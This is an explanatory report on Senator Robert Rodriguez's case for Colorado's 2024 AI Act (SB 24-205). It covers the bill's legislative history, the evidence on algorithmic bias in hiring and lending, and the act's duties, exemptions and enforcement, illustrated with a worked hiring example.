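# Robert Rodriguez's case for the Colorado AI Act and the design of the law

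## How Rodriguez came to the bill and argued for it, 2021 to May 2024

Robert Rodriguez is a Democrat from Denver and the majority leader of the Colorado Senate. He won his seat in 2018, was re-elected in 2022, and previously chaired the committee on business, labor and technology, according to Mayer Brown's *A Conversation With Senator Rodriguez About Colorado’s Landmark AI Law* (2024). In 2024 he sponsored SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, the first broad US state law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, medical care or a place at school. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024. Its duties never took effect because the legislature postponed them from 1 February to 30 June 2026, then replaced the act with a narrower law, SB 26-189, in May 2026. Westword reported that Rodriguez blamed this outcome on the "massive amounts of money" technology companies had spent.

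The act would have put duties on developers, the businesses that build or substantially modify AI systems, and on deployers, the businesses that use systems that help make such decisions. An employer that screens applicants with software it bought would be a deployer, as would a landlord who ranks would-be tenants by a score. Both developers and deployers would have had to guard against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from using an AI system and is based on a protected characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability.

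"Treatment" and "impact" come from older civil-rights law. An employer who throws out applications because women sent them commits disparate treatment, which is intentional. Disparate impact needs no intent, because a practice that looks neutral can still fall harder on a protected group. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes how a disparate impact claim works in US lending law. The plaintiff identifies a specific practice that produces a statistically significant disparity, and the lender must then show that the practice serves a legitimate purpose, which courts have taken to mean only judging creditworthiness. Disparate impact matters a good deal for software because intent is hard to show when a model never sees an applicant's race, yet its scores may still differ by race.

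### From the privacy law to a shared AI bill

Rodriguez came to AI through data privacy. In 2021 he sponsored the Colorado Privacy Act, the third comprehensive state consumer-privacy law in the US, which lets people tell companies to stop collecting their data. The law took three years, including one that the attorney general's office spent settling the rules, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). He later defended the AI bill by pointing to that history.

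Rodriguez also gained an ally through the privacy law. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, had been trying to pass one of his own and asked Rodriguez how he had done it. Maroney's bill passed in 2022. Legislators elsewhere joined them in comparing definitions and mistakes, and many of the same people turned to AI together when ChatGPT made it a political subject.

Their AI group became formal in the summer of 2023. According to Byte Back, a blog on privacy law, it included lawmakers of both parties from nearly thirty states, Maroney led it, and the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, ran the meetings. The group met seven times and heard from outside experts. Members wanted to agree on definitions before anyone filed a bill, so that a company working in many states would not face a different meaning of "artificial intelligence system" in each. In January 2026, Rodriguez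 recalled on Regulatory Oversight's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability*, a law firm's podcast, that some of the definitions came from the European Union's AI Act.

Maroney filed his bill, SB 2, in early February 2024 and shared the template with colleagues in Colorado, Virginia and Vermont. Rodriguez filed SB 24-205 on 10 April, four weeks before the Colorado session ended. His text largely followed Maroney's latest draft but added some local provisions, including one that let the attorney general write rules.

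Critics pointed to the shared text in articles accusing Maroney and Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican, of peddling bills that industry had written. Maroney replied that industry was spending heavily to defeat the legislation, and that he and his colleagues had worked with companies, academics and civil-society groups (Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues, 2024, *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes*).

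### The case he made

Rodriguez argued for the bill in hearings, press events and interviews that spring. On 3 May 2024, the day the Senate passed it, he said that many systems' algorithms "have biases baked in" and could easily produce discriminatory outcomes in housing applications and hiring. His statement appears in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Rodriguez’s Bill to Establish Standards for Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

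He also argued that people should know when a machine is used in a decision about them. "The more this evolves, less and less people know they're touching it," he told the Senate Judiciary Committee on 24 April, according to News From The States' *Colorado lawmakers consider landmark artificial intelligence regulations*. This argument doesn't depend on the claim about bias. Someone turned down by an accurate system may still want to know that a system was involved, and to correct any wrong fact it relied on.

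Rodriguez also argued for responsibility. On 23 May, six days after the signing, he called AI "really cool" and said that "anytime you build or develop a product, there needs to be some accountability," according to Pluribus News' *Colorado senator defends landmark AI law, open to refinements before 2026*. In practice he meant notice to consumers, an assessment of each tool's risks, and a report when something went wrong. He thought this a small demand, and by January 2026, after a year and a half of industry resistance, he described the law as "really asking them to try."

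Rodriguez defended state action at the same May event, saying it was up to states "to take this on to protect their constituents." In 2021, opponents of his privacy bill had also wanted a single federal law instead, and Congress had still not passed one by the time of the podcast. To those who worried about a patchwork of state rules, he answered that companies tend to adopt the strictest rule and apply it everywhere, as they did with cookie notices on websites. That is a fair description of what happened with privacy, but it doesn't address the concerns of a company that objects to the strictest rule. He also dismissed dire predictions about legislation, saying on 18 April, at a joint press event with legislators from other states, "Every bill we run is going to end the world as we know it."

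Finally, he presented the bill as a beginning. He wanted to "build a chassis for common-sense base regulations," he told the committee on 24 April, according to The Sum & Substance's *Legislators give first nod to precedent-setting artificial intelligence regulation bill*. Assessment and disclosure would form the base, and later laws could add what particular fields, such as employment or finance, needed.

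### How well the claim about bias holds up

The Senate Democrats' release said algorithms had proved biased in hiring, housing, financial services and health coverage, but cited no study to support this. The examples that circulated that spring came mostly from press coverage and outside experts. CBS News' *Colorado is first in nation to pass legislation tackling threat of AI* described three. Amazon had abandoned work on a hiring algorithm that learned from old résumés, most of them men's, and marked down résumés containing the word "women's". A class action alleged that a scoring system for rental applicants gave Black and Hispanic people disproportionately low scores. A study found that a system for assessing medical needs had passed over Black patients for special care. These examples suggest that algorithms can be biased, but one was an abandoned project and another an allegation.

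*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provided better evidence on hiring, using records from pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants on how they play a set of online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. In the bill's terms, pymetrics was the developer and the employers were the deployers. The researchers tested for disparate impact with the "four-fifths" test that US regulators use. Under this test, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group, and a shortfall counts only if it is statistically significant.

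Across all applications, the software passed the test for adverse impact. It recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But US guidelines call for assessing discrimination job by job. Bommasani and colleagues did this and found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data. Those positions had received roughly a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. These disparities appeared even though the games carry no overt sign of race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model it built.

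The study does not show that any employer broke the law, because a practice with a disparate impact can still be lawful if it serves a real business need. The researchers also could not tell who would have done the jobs well or what hiring managers did with the recommendations. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and games may work differently from résumé screening.

The evidence on lending is more mixed. Coots and colleagues examined 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform funded in 2019. They reasoned that if a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn about the same return, so a group whose loans earn more is probably paying too much. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. By this measure, women overpaid for their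 level of risk and Black borrowers got comparatively good terms.

The lender withheld its risk score, so the researchers built a substitute from the same variables, leaving out race and sex. It overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers'. Adding race and sex to the model corrected both errors, but fair-lending law forbids a lender to do that. The audit covers only prices, so a lender could refuse qualified minority applicants and still pass by treating the rest fairly. The researchers also had to use estimates of each borrower's race and sex, because the law bars lenders from collecting them for such loans.

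Newer results on language models, the kind of AI that had prompted legislators to act, partly conflict with Rodriguez's argument. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, and the model had to accept or reject each for a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored White names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the thirteen later models, nine favored Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear gap.

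In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as any demographic effect they measured, or more. Both experiments used invented applicants and signaled race only through names, so the results don't establish how a product in use behaves. Vohra and Ravikiran could not rule out a modest penalty in the lending and triage rankings.

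"Baked in" is an overstatement if it means a fixed bias that always runs against the same people. The pymetrics and lending audits support a narrower claim. In both cases, outsiders obtained data from a working system and found disparities that nobody seems to have intended. At pymetrics, the disparities did not show in the overall totals. These findings are arguably a better reason for requiring companies to look for disparities than the one Rodriguez gave.

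### The hearing of 24 April 2024

The Senate Judiciary Committee took up the bill on a Wednesday evening, two weeks before the end of the session. Rodriguez brought an amendment that replaced the entire text, largely to keep pace with changes in Connecticut. Every witness asked the committee to amend or kill the bill, except for a group of students whose support surprised him.

Many objected to the haste. Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and Michael McReynolds of the Governor's Office of Information Technology both wanted a task force to study the subject first. McReynolds warned that a rule that looked sensible now could soon be obsolete. Others found the text too vague to follow. Jon Nordmark, who runs the software company Iterate.AI, expected to lay off developers to pay lawyers. Senator Kevin Van Winkle, a Republican, said the hearing had shown how unsettled the definitions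 were, even that of "artificial intelligence." Labor's representative opposed the bill as too weak.

Van Winkle also made the more basic point that discrimination was already illegal, whether a person or a machine committed it. Kouri Marshall of the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, preferred to strengthen existing civil-rights law. Their argument has some merit. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Those claims rest on older statutes. Christine Webber, a lawyer in the rental-scoring case, gave the best answer when she told reporters in May 2024, "The existing laws don't work if we can't get at least some basic information." Rejected applicants are unlikely to sue over a score if they don't know that software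 scored them.

Rodriguez replied to the demand for a task force that rulemaking would do the same work without the delay. He had already moved the start date from July to October 2025, and he expected the attorney general's office to use the time before then to settle details, as it had with privacy. If conflicts remained, he said, legislators would have another year "to come back and do tweaks." The committee approved the bill 3–2, with Democrats in favor and Republicans against.

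His reply was weaker than it sounded. The act as passed allowed the attorney general to write rules but did not require him to, and those rules could not change the act's definitions. The legislature also created a study group through a separate bill, so the opponents got their task force after the law passed instead of before. In January 2026, Rodriguez conceded that despite his talks with the technology industry, he had probably not done enough with small startups.

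### A narrower bill, and Colorado on its own

The bill narrowed as it moved through the legislature. The introduced version, Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), covered much more than hiring and loans. It would have required developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to document their training data and adopt a copyright policy. It would also have required machine-readable marks on AI-made images, audio, video and text. It covered decisions in ten areas and would have let district attorneys enforce the law alongside the attorney general.

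Lawmakers removed the duties on general-purpose models and synthetic content. They also dropped criminal justice and "essential goods and services" from the areas the bill covered, left enforcement to the attorney general alone, and moved the start date to 1 February 2026. "Is this bill everything I wanted? No," Rodriguez told the Senate on 3 May, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. He said the bill kept its core, which dealt with discrimination by high-risk systems.

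Few people outside the legislature were asking for even that much. Of the seventeen witnesses at the House committee hearing on 4 May, one spoke in favor, four were opposed and eleven wanted amendments, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024). The last, from the attorney general's department, was neutral. The committee passed the bill 7–4.

Meanwhile the plan for matching state laws was failing. Connecticut's Senate had passed Maroney's bill 24–12 on the same day as Rodriguez's first hearing, but Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat and former businessman, threatened a veto. Newsday (2024) reported that he feared the bill might stifle innovation and leave Connecticut an outlier. The bill died on 7 May. Rodriguez could now drop his own bill or make Colorado the outlier. The second choice weakened one of his better arguments, because a template that only one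 state has adopted does nothing to prevent a patchwork. He went ahead despite calls from the Polis administration to settle for a task force.

The House approved the bill by 41 votes to 22 on 8 May, the last day of the session, with about six Democrats and most Republicans voting against it. The Senate vote was 28 to 7. Polis signed the bill "with reservations" on 17 May. Seven states had considered bills of this kind that spring, and only Colorado's became law.

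## What the 2024 act covered and what it required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205*, which Polis signed, added seven sections to the state's consumer-protection statutes, numbered 6-1-1701 to 6-1-1707. Section 1701 defined terms, 1702 set out the duties of developers, and 1703 set out those of deployers. Section 1704 covered disclosing AI to the people who deal with it, 1705 listed exemptions, 1706 covered enforcement, and 1707 covered rulemaking.

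To illustrate the duties, suppose a Colorado company with 400 employees wants to hire an accountant. It licenses a software vendor's tool that reads résumés and ranks the applicants. Two hundred people apply. A recruiter reads the top 20 résumés, interviews five people and hires one. The company rejects Dana, a Colorado resident whom the tool ranked 85th.

### Which systems counted as high-risk

Section 1701(2) defined an "artificial intelligence system" as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, that can influence physical or virtual environments. This definition is very broad and probably covers a spam filter. But most of the act's duties applied only to high-risk systems, and whether a system was high-risk depended on the decision it helped make.

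Section 1701(3) defined a consequential decision as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident received education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on the cost or terms of any of these. Under section 1701(9), a system was high-risk if it made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. Section 1701(11) required a substantial factor to be generated by an AI system, assist in making the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. Any AI-generated prediction or recommendation about a person counted if someone used it as a basis for the decision.

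The ranking tool meets these conditions. The recruiter made the final choice, but the ranking determined which résumés she read, and with a different ranking she could have seen Dana's. Loeb & Loeb's *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, also gives résumé scanning as an example of a high-risk use.

Section 1701(9)(b) excluded systems meant for "a narrow procedural task", a phrase the act left undefined. It also excluded systems meant to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, as long as the systems were not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review. Software that checks afterward whether one recruiter rejects far more people than the others would probably be excluded.

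The same provision excluded eighteen kinds of technology unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. These included calculators, databases, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, firewalls, spam filters, video games and anti-fraud tools that do not use facial recognition. They also included chatbots that give information, make recommendations or answer questions under a use policy that prohibits discriminatory or harmful content. A spreadsheet of applicants' phone numbers was excluded, but one with an AI feature that scored the applicants would have been covered. A chatbot that explained the company's benefits was also excluded, unless the recruiter used it to rank résumés.

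The list was circular because it excluded tools from the high-risk category unless they met the definition of that category, so it didn't change who had duties. The condition about a use policy also had no legal effect, because a chatbot without one still fell outside the definition until it influenced a consequential decision. Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024), in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, suggested that the sponsor probably included the list for clarity and to win over stakeholders who feared an overbroad law. Chamber of Progress' *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025), a letter to the state's AI task force, argued instead that such a long list amounted to an admission that the definition of AI was too broad. The definition was broad, but that mattered less than the letter implied, because the heavier duties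 depended on the decision a system influenced rather than the technology it used.

Reason Foundation's *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers* objected more persuasively that the text did not say how much an AI system had to assist in a decision to be covered, so software that filters out incomplete job applications might count. This is a harder case than the spell-checker because filtering looks like a narrow procedural task but can end someone's chance of a job. Unlike the list of eighteen exclusions, the exclusion for narrow tasks had no clause that brought a system back under the act, so an employer would have had a decent but not certain argument that its filter was exempt.

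### What the vendor would have owed

In the example, the vendor is the developer and the company is the deployer. The act applied to both regardless of their revenue or how much data they handled, which Rice and colleagues contrasted with state privacy laws. A deployer could also become a developer by substantially modifying the tool, which section 1701(10) defined as making a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. If the company retrained the tool on the résumés of people it had hired before, it might well have taken on the vendor's duties as well as its own. Changes that came from the tool's own learning after the sale did not count if the company had planned for them in its first impact assessment and the technical documentation covered them.

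Both businesses had to take reasonable care to shield consumers from any risk of algorithmic discrimination that they knew about or should have foreseen, and meeting the act's specific duties would have helped them show that care. The protected characteristics in section 1701(1) were age, color, disability, ethnicity, genetic information, limited proficiency in English, national origin, race, religion, reproductive health, sex and veteran status, plus any others protected by state or federal law. The act did not count a company's own testing for bias as discrimination, nor did it count using a system solely to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

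The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact. Rice and colleagues thought that word might indicate that Rodriguez did not mean to expand civil-rights law. Reason Foundation thought the act did expand it, because it covered disparate impact, while most people who sue for discrimination in Colorado have to prove intent. The word "unlawful" supports Rice and colleagues' reading, but it doesn't specify which other law would have determined what was unlawful.

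Section 1702(2) would have required the vendor to give the company a statement of the tool's foreseeable uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses. The vendor would also have had to provide documentation describing the type of data used to build the tool, the tool's limitations and discrimination risks, how the vendor had tested it and tried to reduce those risks, and how a person should use and monitor it. Under section 1702(3), the vendor would have had to supply, as far as feasible, whatever the company needed for its own impact assessment, such as a model card (a short standard description of a model). Section 1702(4) would have required the vendor to state publicly, on its website or in a public inventory, what types of high-risk systems it offered and how it managed discrimination risks.

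The duty in section 1702(5) drew the strongest objections. If the vendor learned from its own testing that the tool had caused, or probably had caused, algorithmic discrimination, or received a credible report of it from a deployer, it had 90 days to disclose the risks to the attorney general and to every deployer and other developer it knew of. For example, if another customer credibly reported that the tool was unlawfully marking down applicants over fifty, the vendor would have had to tell the company in the example about that risk too.

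Connecticut's bill had not gone this far. Industry groups argued that developers cannot easily discover discrimination by their customers, and Rice and colleagues added that it may be hard to tell bias against one person from an illegal pattern. The strength of the first argument depends on the product. A vendor whose customers run the software on their own machines may never see the results, but pymetrics had records of job applications to many of its customers.

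The vendor could withhold trade secrets, information protected by other laws, and anything that would create a security risk. Civil-society groups saw the trade-secret exception as a potential loophole.

### What the employer would have owed

Under section 1703(2), the company first had to set up a risk management policy and program. The program had to name the principles, processes and staff the company used to find, record and reduce discrimination risks, and the company had to keep reviewing it. It also had to be reasonable given recognized guidance such as the NIST AI RMF, the company's size, the kind of systems it used, and the sensitivity and volume of the data. One program could cover several systems.

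The company also had to complete an impact assessment under section 1703(3), or hire someone to complete it. The assessment had to cover seven items, each to the extent that the company knew the information or could reasonably get it. The right-hand column gives invented entries for the ranking tool.

| Required content | What the company might have written |
|---|---|
| Purpose, intended uses, context and benefits | The tool ranks applicants for office jobs so that recruiters have fewer résumés to read. |
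| Known or foreseeable discrimination risks, and steps to reduce them | Gaps in employment could lower the rank of women who took time off to raise children, so the vendor turned that factor off. |
| Categories of input data, and the outputs | Résumés and the job description go in, and a ranked list comes out. |
| Categories of data used to customize the system, if any | None. The company uses the standard version. |
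| Metrics for performance, and known limitations | Recruiters judged 16 of the top 20 applicants qualified. The tool reads scanned résumés poorly. |
| Transparency measures | A notice on the application page tells people about the tool. |
| Monitoring and safeguards after deployment | Each month a recruiter reads a random sample of low-ranked résumés. |

The company had to complete an assessment when it deployed the tool, at least once a year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification becoming available. After a modification, it also had to state how closely its use of the tool had matched what the vendor intended. One assessment could cover a set of comparable systems, and the company could reuse one it had done for another law if it was similar enough. The company had to keep the records for at least three years after it last used the tool.

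The company would not have had to file its policy, assessments and records, but the attorney general could have demanded them, and the company would have had 90 days to hand them over. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer who appeared with Rodriguez on the Regulatory Oversight podcast, recalled that someone had suggested making every company file its assessments. The idea failed because the state would have had to pay to store the assessments and to have people read them.

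Section 1703(3)(g) separately required a review, at least once a year, to check that the tool was not causing algorithmic discrimination. The act prescribed no test for this. Rice and colleagues saw that as an advantage over New York City's hiring law, which mandates particular audits and has drawn criticism for its metrics. They also reported advocates' worry that companies would have too much room to declare their own systems fair. That worry is reasonable, since the pymetrics software passed when judged on overall totals but not when judged job by job. The act did not specify which of those two comparisons an employer should run, although the attorney general could have written rules on it.

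The company also had to describe on its website the types of high-risk systems it used, how it managed their risks, and the nature, source and extent of the information it collected. If it discovered that the tool had caused algorithmic discrimination, section 1703(7) required it to notify the attorney general within 90 days. According to Rice (2026) in *SB 189*, the bill that became the 2026 act kept a reduced form of the consumer notices but dropped the risk program and the assessments.

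### What the applicant would have been entitled to

Section 1703(4)(a) required the company to tell Dana, before it made the decision, that it was using a high-risk system to help. The company also had to state the tool's purpose and the nature of the decision, describe the system in plain language, and give her contact details and directions to the website statement. If she had a right under the Colorado Privacy Act to opt out of this kind of profiling, the company had to tell her that too.

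When the company rejected Dana, section 1703(4)(b) also required it to give her the principal reason or reasons, including how and how much the tool had contributed, what type of data it had processed and where the data came from. The company might have written that the job required five years of experience, that the tool had found two on the résumé she uploaded, and that her low rank had kept the résumé from the recruiter. If the tool had misread a date, Dana could have corrected the date.

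She could also have appealed, and a human would have had to review the appeal if that was technically feasible, as it plainly is for a résumé. The act made an exception where an appeal was not in the consumer's best interest, such as when delay might endanger the person's life. It did not require the company to reverse the decision.

Businesses raised some of their most concrete objections to the act over these rights. Chris Erickson, a venture capitalist, gave The Colorado Sun (2025) the example of a restaurant that hires one hostess from a hundred applicants. He said the other 99 could demand an explanation and appeal, even though the job was filled. Jon Nordmark of Iterate.ai, by then a member of the task force, had about 100 staff, four openings and more than 4,600 active applications, and he feared that 2,000 people might ask for detailed explanations (The Colorado Sun, 2025).

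The act was stricter than Nordmark assumed. If a high-risk system had been a substantial factor in a rejection, the employer owed the applicant the statement whether or not she asked for it. A template could have supplied much of it, and lawyers who spoke to the newspaper expected outside hiring services to handle the appeals. Erickson's point about the filled job is harder to answer. The act made no exception for filled jobs, and a failed 2025 bill in the Colorado General Assembly would have removed the right to appeal competitive and time-limited decisions. Even when an appeal isn't useful, an applicant who learns from the explanation that the tool misread her résumé can fix it before she applies elsewhere.

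A separate rule in section 1704 covered AI systems intended to interact with consumers, whether or not they were high-risk. It required that people be told they were dealing with an AI, unless this would have been obvious to a reasonable person. The rule would not have applied to the ranking tool, which does not interact with Dana, but it would have applied to a chatbot that arranged her interview the way a human assistant would. The act's broad definition of AI did matter for this rule. Rice and colleagues noted that Utah's comparable rule covered only generative AI, and that California's covered only bots meant to mislead.

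### The same tool at a company of 30

If the employer had 30 staff, section 1703(6) would have exempted it from the risk management program, the impact assessment and annual review, and the website statement.

The company had to meet the exemption's conditions for as long as it used the tool. It had to have fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees and use the tool only in ways the vendor had disclosed. It could not train the tool on its own data, and any further learning by the tool had to draw on data from other sources. If the vendor had given the company a completed impact assessment with contents substantially similar to those the act required, the company had to make it available to consumers.

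Dana would have lost very little, because the small company still owed her the notice before the decision and the reasons, correction and appeal after it. It also had to use reasonable care, report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general, and disclose a chatbot that might pass for a person. The Colorado Sun's description of companies with fewer than 50 workers as "exempt" was therefore too broad. Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, also overstated the exemption when she objected that the act allowed smaller companies to discriminate.

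In Connecticut, James Maroney had said the exemption was meant for small businesses with few resources that buy off-the-shelf products such as hiring tools. But a tool's effect depends on how many people it is used to assess, and a firm with 30 employees can receive thousands of applications. A California bill from the same year, AB 2930, would have exempted employers from an impact assessment only if they had fewer than 25 employees and their tools affected fewer than 1,000 people a year.

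### Exemptions by sector

Section 1705 treated some businesses as already compliant because other rules applied to them. An insurer was in full compliance if it was subject to Colorado's existing law on insurers' use of outside consumer data, algorithms and predictive models. Read literally, this exemption would have covered every AI system an insurer used, including one that ranked résumés.

Banks and credit unions had to meet stricter conditions. A regulator had to examine them under published rules or guidance on high-risk AI that were substantially equivalent to the act or stricter. Those rules or guidance also had to require regular audits for compliance with anti-discrimination law, as well as action to reduce algorithmic discrimination.

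The act did not apply to systems that a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared, or to systems that met substantially equivalent federal standards. It also exempted work under contracts with the Defense Department, the Commerce Department or NASA, unless the system helped make decisions about jobs or housing.

The health-care exemption was the least clear. It applied to health-care providers and other entities covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, when they gave AI-generated recommendations that needed a provider to implement them and that "are not considered to be high risk". Rice and colleagues could not tell whether "high risk" here meant the same as in the act's main definition. If it did, the exemption mostly applied to systems that the act already didn't cover. Anyone who relied on an exemption had to prove that it applied.

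### The complaint about trivial uses

Many businesses thought the act covered things unrelated to discrimination. Vivek Krishnamurthy, a law professor on the task force, told The Colorado Sun that the act did not cover spell-check or photo-editing software, and that a business outside the eight areas had nothing to worry about. He was right, except that the chatbot rule also applied to businesses outside those areas.

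On the Regulatory Oversight podcast in January 2026, Rodriguez described someone on the task force who put photographs of medical equipment on a website. A lawyer had told this person that the act applied because it mentioned health care. Rodriguez answered, "No, because you're not discriminating."

His conclusion was correct, but his reason was wrong. Whether the photographer discriminated was irrelevant, because photographing a hospital bed involves no consequential decision about anyone's health care. The 400-employee company would have owed Dana her notices, and the state its assessments on demand, even if its tool had treated everyone fairly. The bill's own sponsor blurred the distinction between being covered by the law and discriminating, so it is not surprising that small businesses paid lawyers to explain it and sometimes got bad advice.

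Rodriguez conceded on the podcast that the scope probably needed narrowing and that the meaning of consequential decisions, disparate impact and discrimination had to be "fine-tuned so they know what it applies to." Three business groups had asked for similar changes in December 2024. In *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, Champoux (2024) asked on their behalf for tighter definitions of algorithmic discrimination, high-risk systems, consequential decisions and substantial factors. He also wanted to replace the consumer's appeal with a chance to report concerns to the attorney general.

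Rodriguez chaired the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, which heard these requests. In its *Report and Recommendations* (2025), the task force thought that agreement on a more specific definition of consequential decisions could be reached with more time. It found firm disagreement on "substantial factor", the small-business exemption and the right to appeal.

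## How reasonable care was to be judged and enforced

The 2024 act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks of bias in AI systems, rather than forbidding biased systems outright. Only the attorney general could have enforced that duty. In an enforcement action, companies that carried out their other duties under the act would have been presumed to have used reasonable care, and companies that found and fixed their own violations would have had a defense.

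### What reasonable care meant

Reasonable care is the standard of negligence law. For example, a driver who hits a pedestrian is liable only if she failed to drive as a careful person would have, given what she knew or should have known. The act applied this standard to software but did not define reasonable care, so whether it had been taken would have depended on the facts of each case.

Suppose the 400-employee company's ranking tool placed women too low. If the vendor had warned the company, the risk was known. Without a warning, a court would probably still have called the risk foreseeable if the tool penalized gaps in employment, since women more often take time off to raise children. But if the tool marked down a résumé template that one Vietnamese community center handed out, neither the company nor the vendor could reasonably have foreseen it. Once the company's annual review found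 the problem, the risk would have been known and the company would have had to deal with it. Published research can also make a risk foreseeable. After the pymetrics audit, a vendor of hiring software could hardly claim it had no reason to check its results job by job.

The act went further than ordinary negligence law in one respect: the attorney general did not have to show that anyone had suffered discrimination, whereas someone who sues for negligence normally has to show harm. Logan Cerkovnik, who runs the Denver company Thumper.ai, asked in Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024) whether the law was shifting "from actual discrimination to the risk of discrimination." The law did make that shift, so a company that ignored an obvious risk could have violated it before anyone lost a job as a result.

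A company that took reasonable care did not breach the general duty even if its tool discriminated. *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a guide from the National Association of Attorneys General, leaves this out when it describes the act as making it unlawful for an AI system to cause a disparate impact.

### Why the developer's duty was narrower

The deployer had to guard against any known or foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, while the developer had to guard only against risks "arising from the intended and contracted uses" of its system. Neither the introduced bill nor the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024), the rewrite that Rodriguez brought to the April hearing, contained that limit. It appeared in a Senate floor amendment, the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment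 L 003* (2024).

Developers needed the limit partly because another definition changed. In the introduced bill, a system was high-risk only if someone had "specifically developed and marketed" it, or substantially modified it, for consequential decisions. In the enacted version, a system was high-risk if it made or substantially influenced such a decision "when deployed", so a customer could turn an ordinary product into a high-risk one. Without the limit, a developer might have had to guard against every foreseeable use its customers made of a system.

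Cerkovnik, who planned to offer large language models, had this worry. He wondered whether he had to stop banks from uploading loan applications to the models, in case someone later blamed his company for the result. If his contracts ruled out lending decisions, he would have had no duty of care over them, and the bank would have been responsible. If the contracts said nothing about lending, the answer is less clear, because a contract for a general-purpose tool might cover any lawful use. He might still have owed customers documentation, since the act required developers of high-risk systems to describe foreseeable uses as well as intended ones.

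### The rebuttable presumption

If the attorney general had sued the company for failing to use reasonable care, the company could have answered that it had carried out its other duties, such as the impact assessment and the notices, and had followed any rules he had issued. The court would then have presumed that the company had used reasonable care, and the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise. He might have done so with emails showing that managers knew the tool failed older applicants in some jobs but reported only the overall totals.

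The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon called this protection "somewhat circular", because a company gets a presumption of compliance only after showing that it complied (Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law*). Read literally, the text was even more circular, because it gave the presumption to a company that "complied with this section", and the same section contained the duty of reasonable care. But a court would probably have read the phrase to mean the specific duties, since otherwise the presumption would have done nothing. On that reading, the presumption was useful because a company can prove that it sent a notice much more easily than it can prove that it was careful.

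The presumption helped small employers even more. The 30-person company in the earlier example did not have to run a risk program or complete an impact assessment, so it could apparently have qualified for the presumption without doing either.

Industry wanted firmer protection than a presumption. A draft of consolidated proposals on the Colorado General Assembly's website would have removed the word "presumption" and said that a compliant developer "shall be deemed" to have used reasonable care. The attorney general could then have won only by showing that the developer had missed one of its specific duties, and the managers' emails would no longer have mattered.

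### The affirmative defense

The presumption applied only to reasonable care. The affirmative defense in section 1706(3) could have defeated a claim over any violation of the act, including a missing notice, if the company proved two things.

First, it had to show that it had discovered and cured the violation through one of three routes:

- feedback that it encouraged deployers or users to give
- adversarial testing or red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail
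- an internal review

The defense therefore depended partly on how the company learned of the problem. If a newspaper or the attorney general found it first, the company would probably lose the defense. If the company learned of it from a complaint through a feedback form on the application page, the defense might still have applied, which gave companies a reason to invite complaints.

The act did not define what counted as curing a violation. If the tool had wrongly ranked women low for the accountant's job, the vendor could have corrected the setting in an afternoon, but the company had already hired someone. It is unclear whether the company would also have had to contact the women it had rejected.

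For its first year, from July 2025 to June 2026, the introduced bill would have required an enforcer to notify a company of a violation before suing and, if the violation could be cured, allow 60 days to cure it. Lawmakers dropped that period, and the version they enacted helped only companies that caught their own mistakes. A right to cure returned in the 2026 act.

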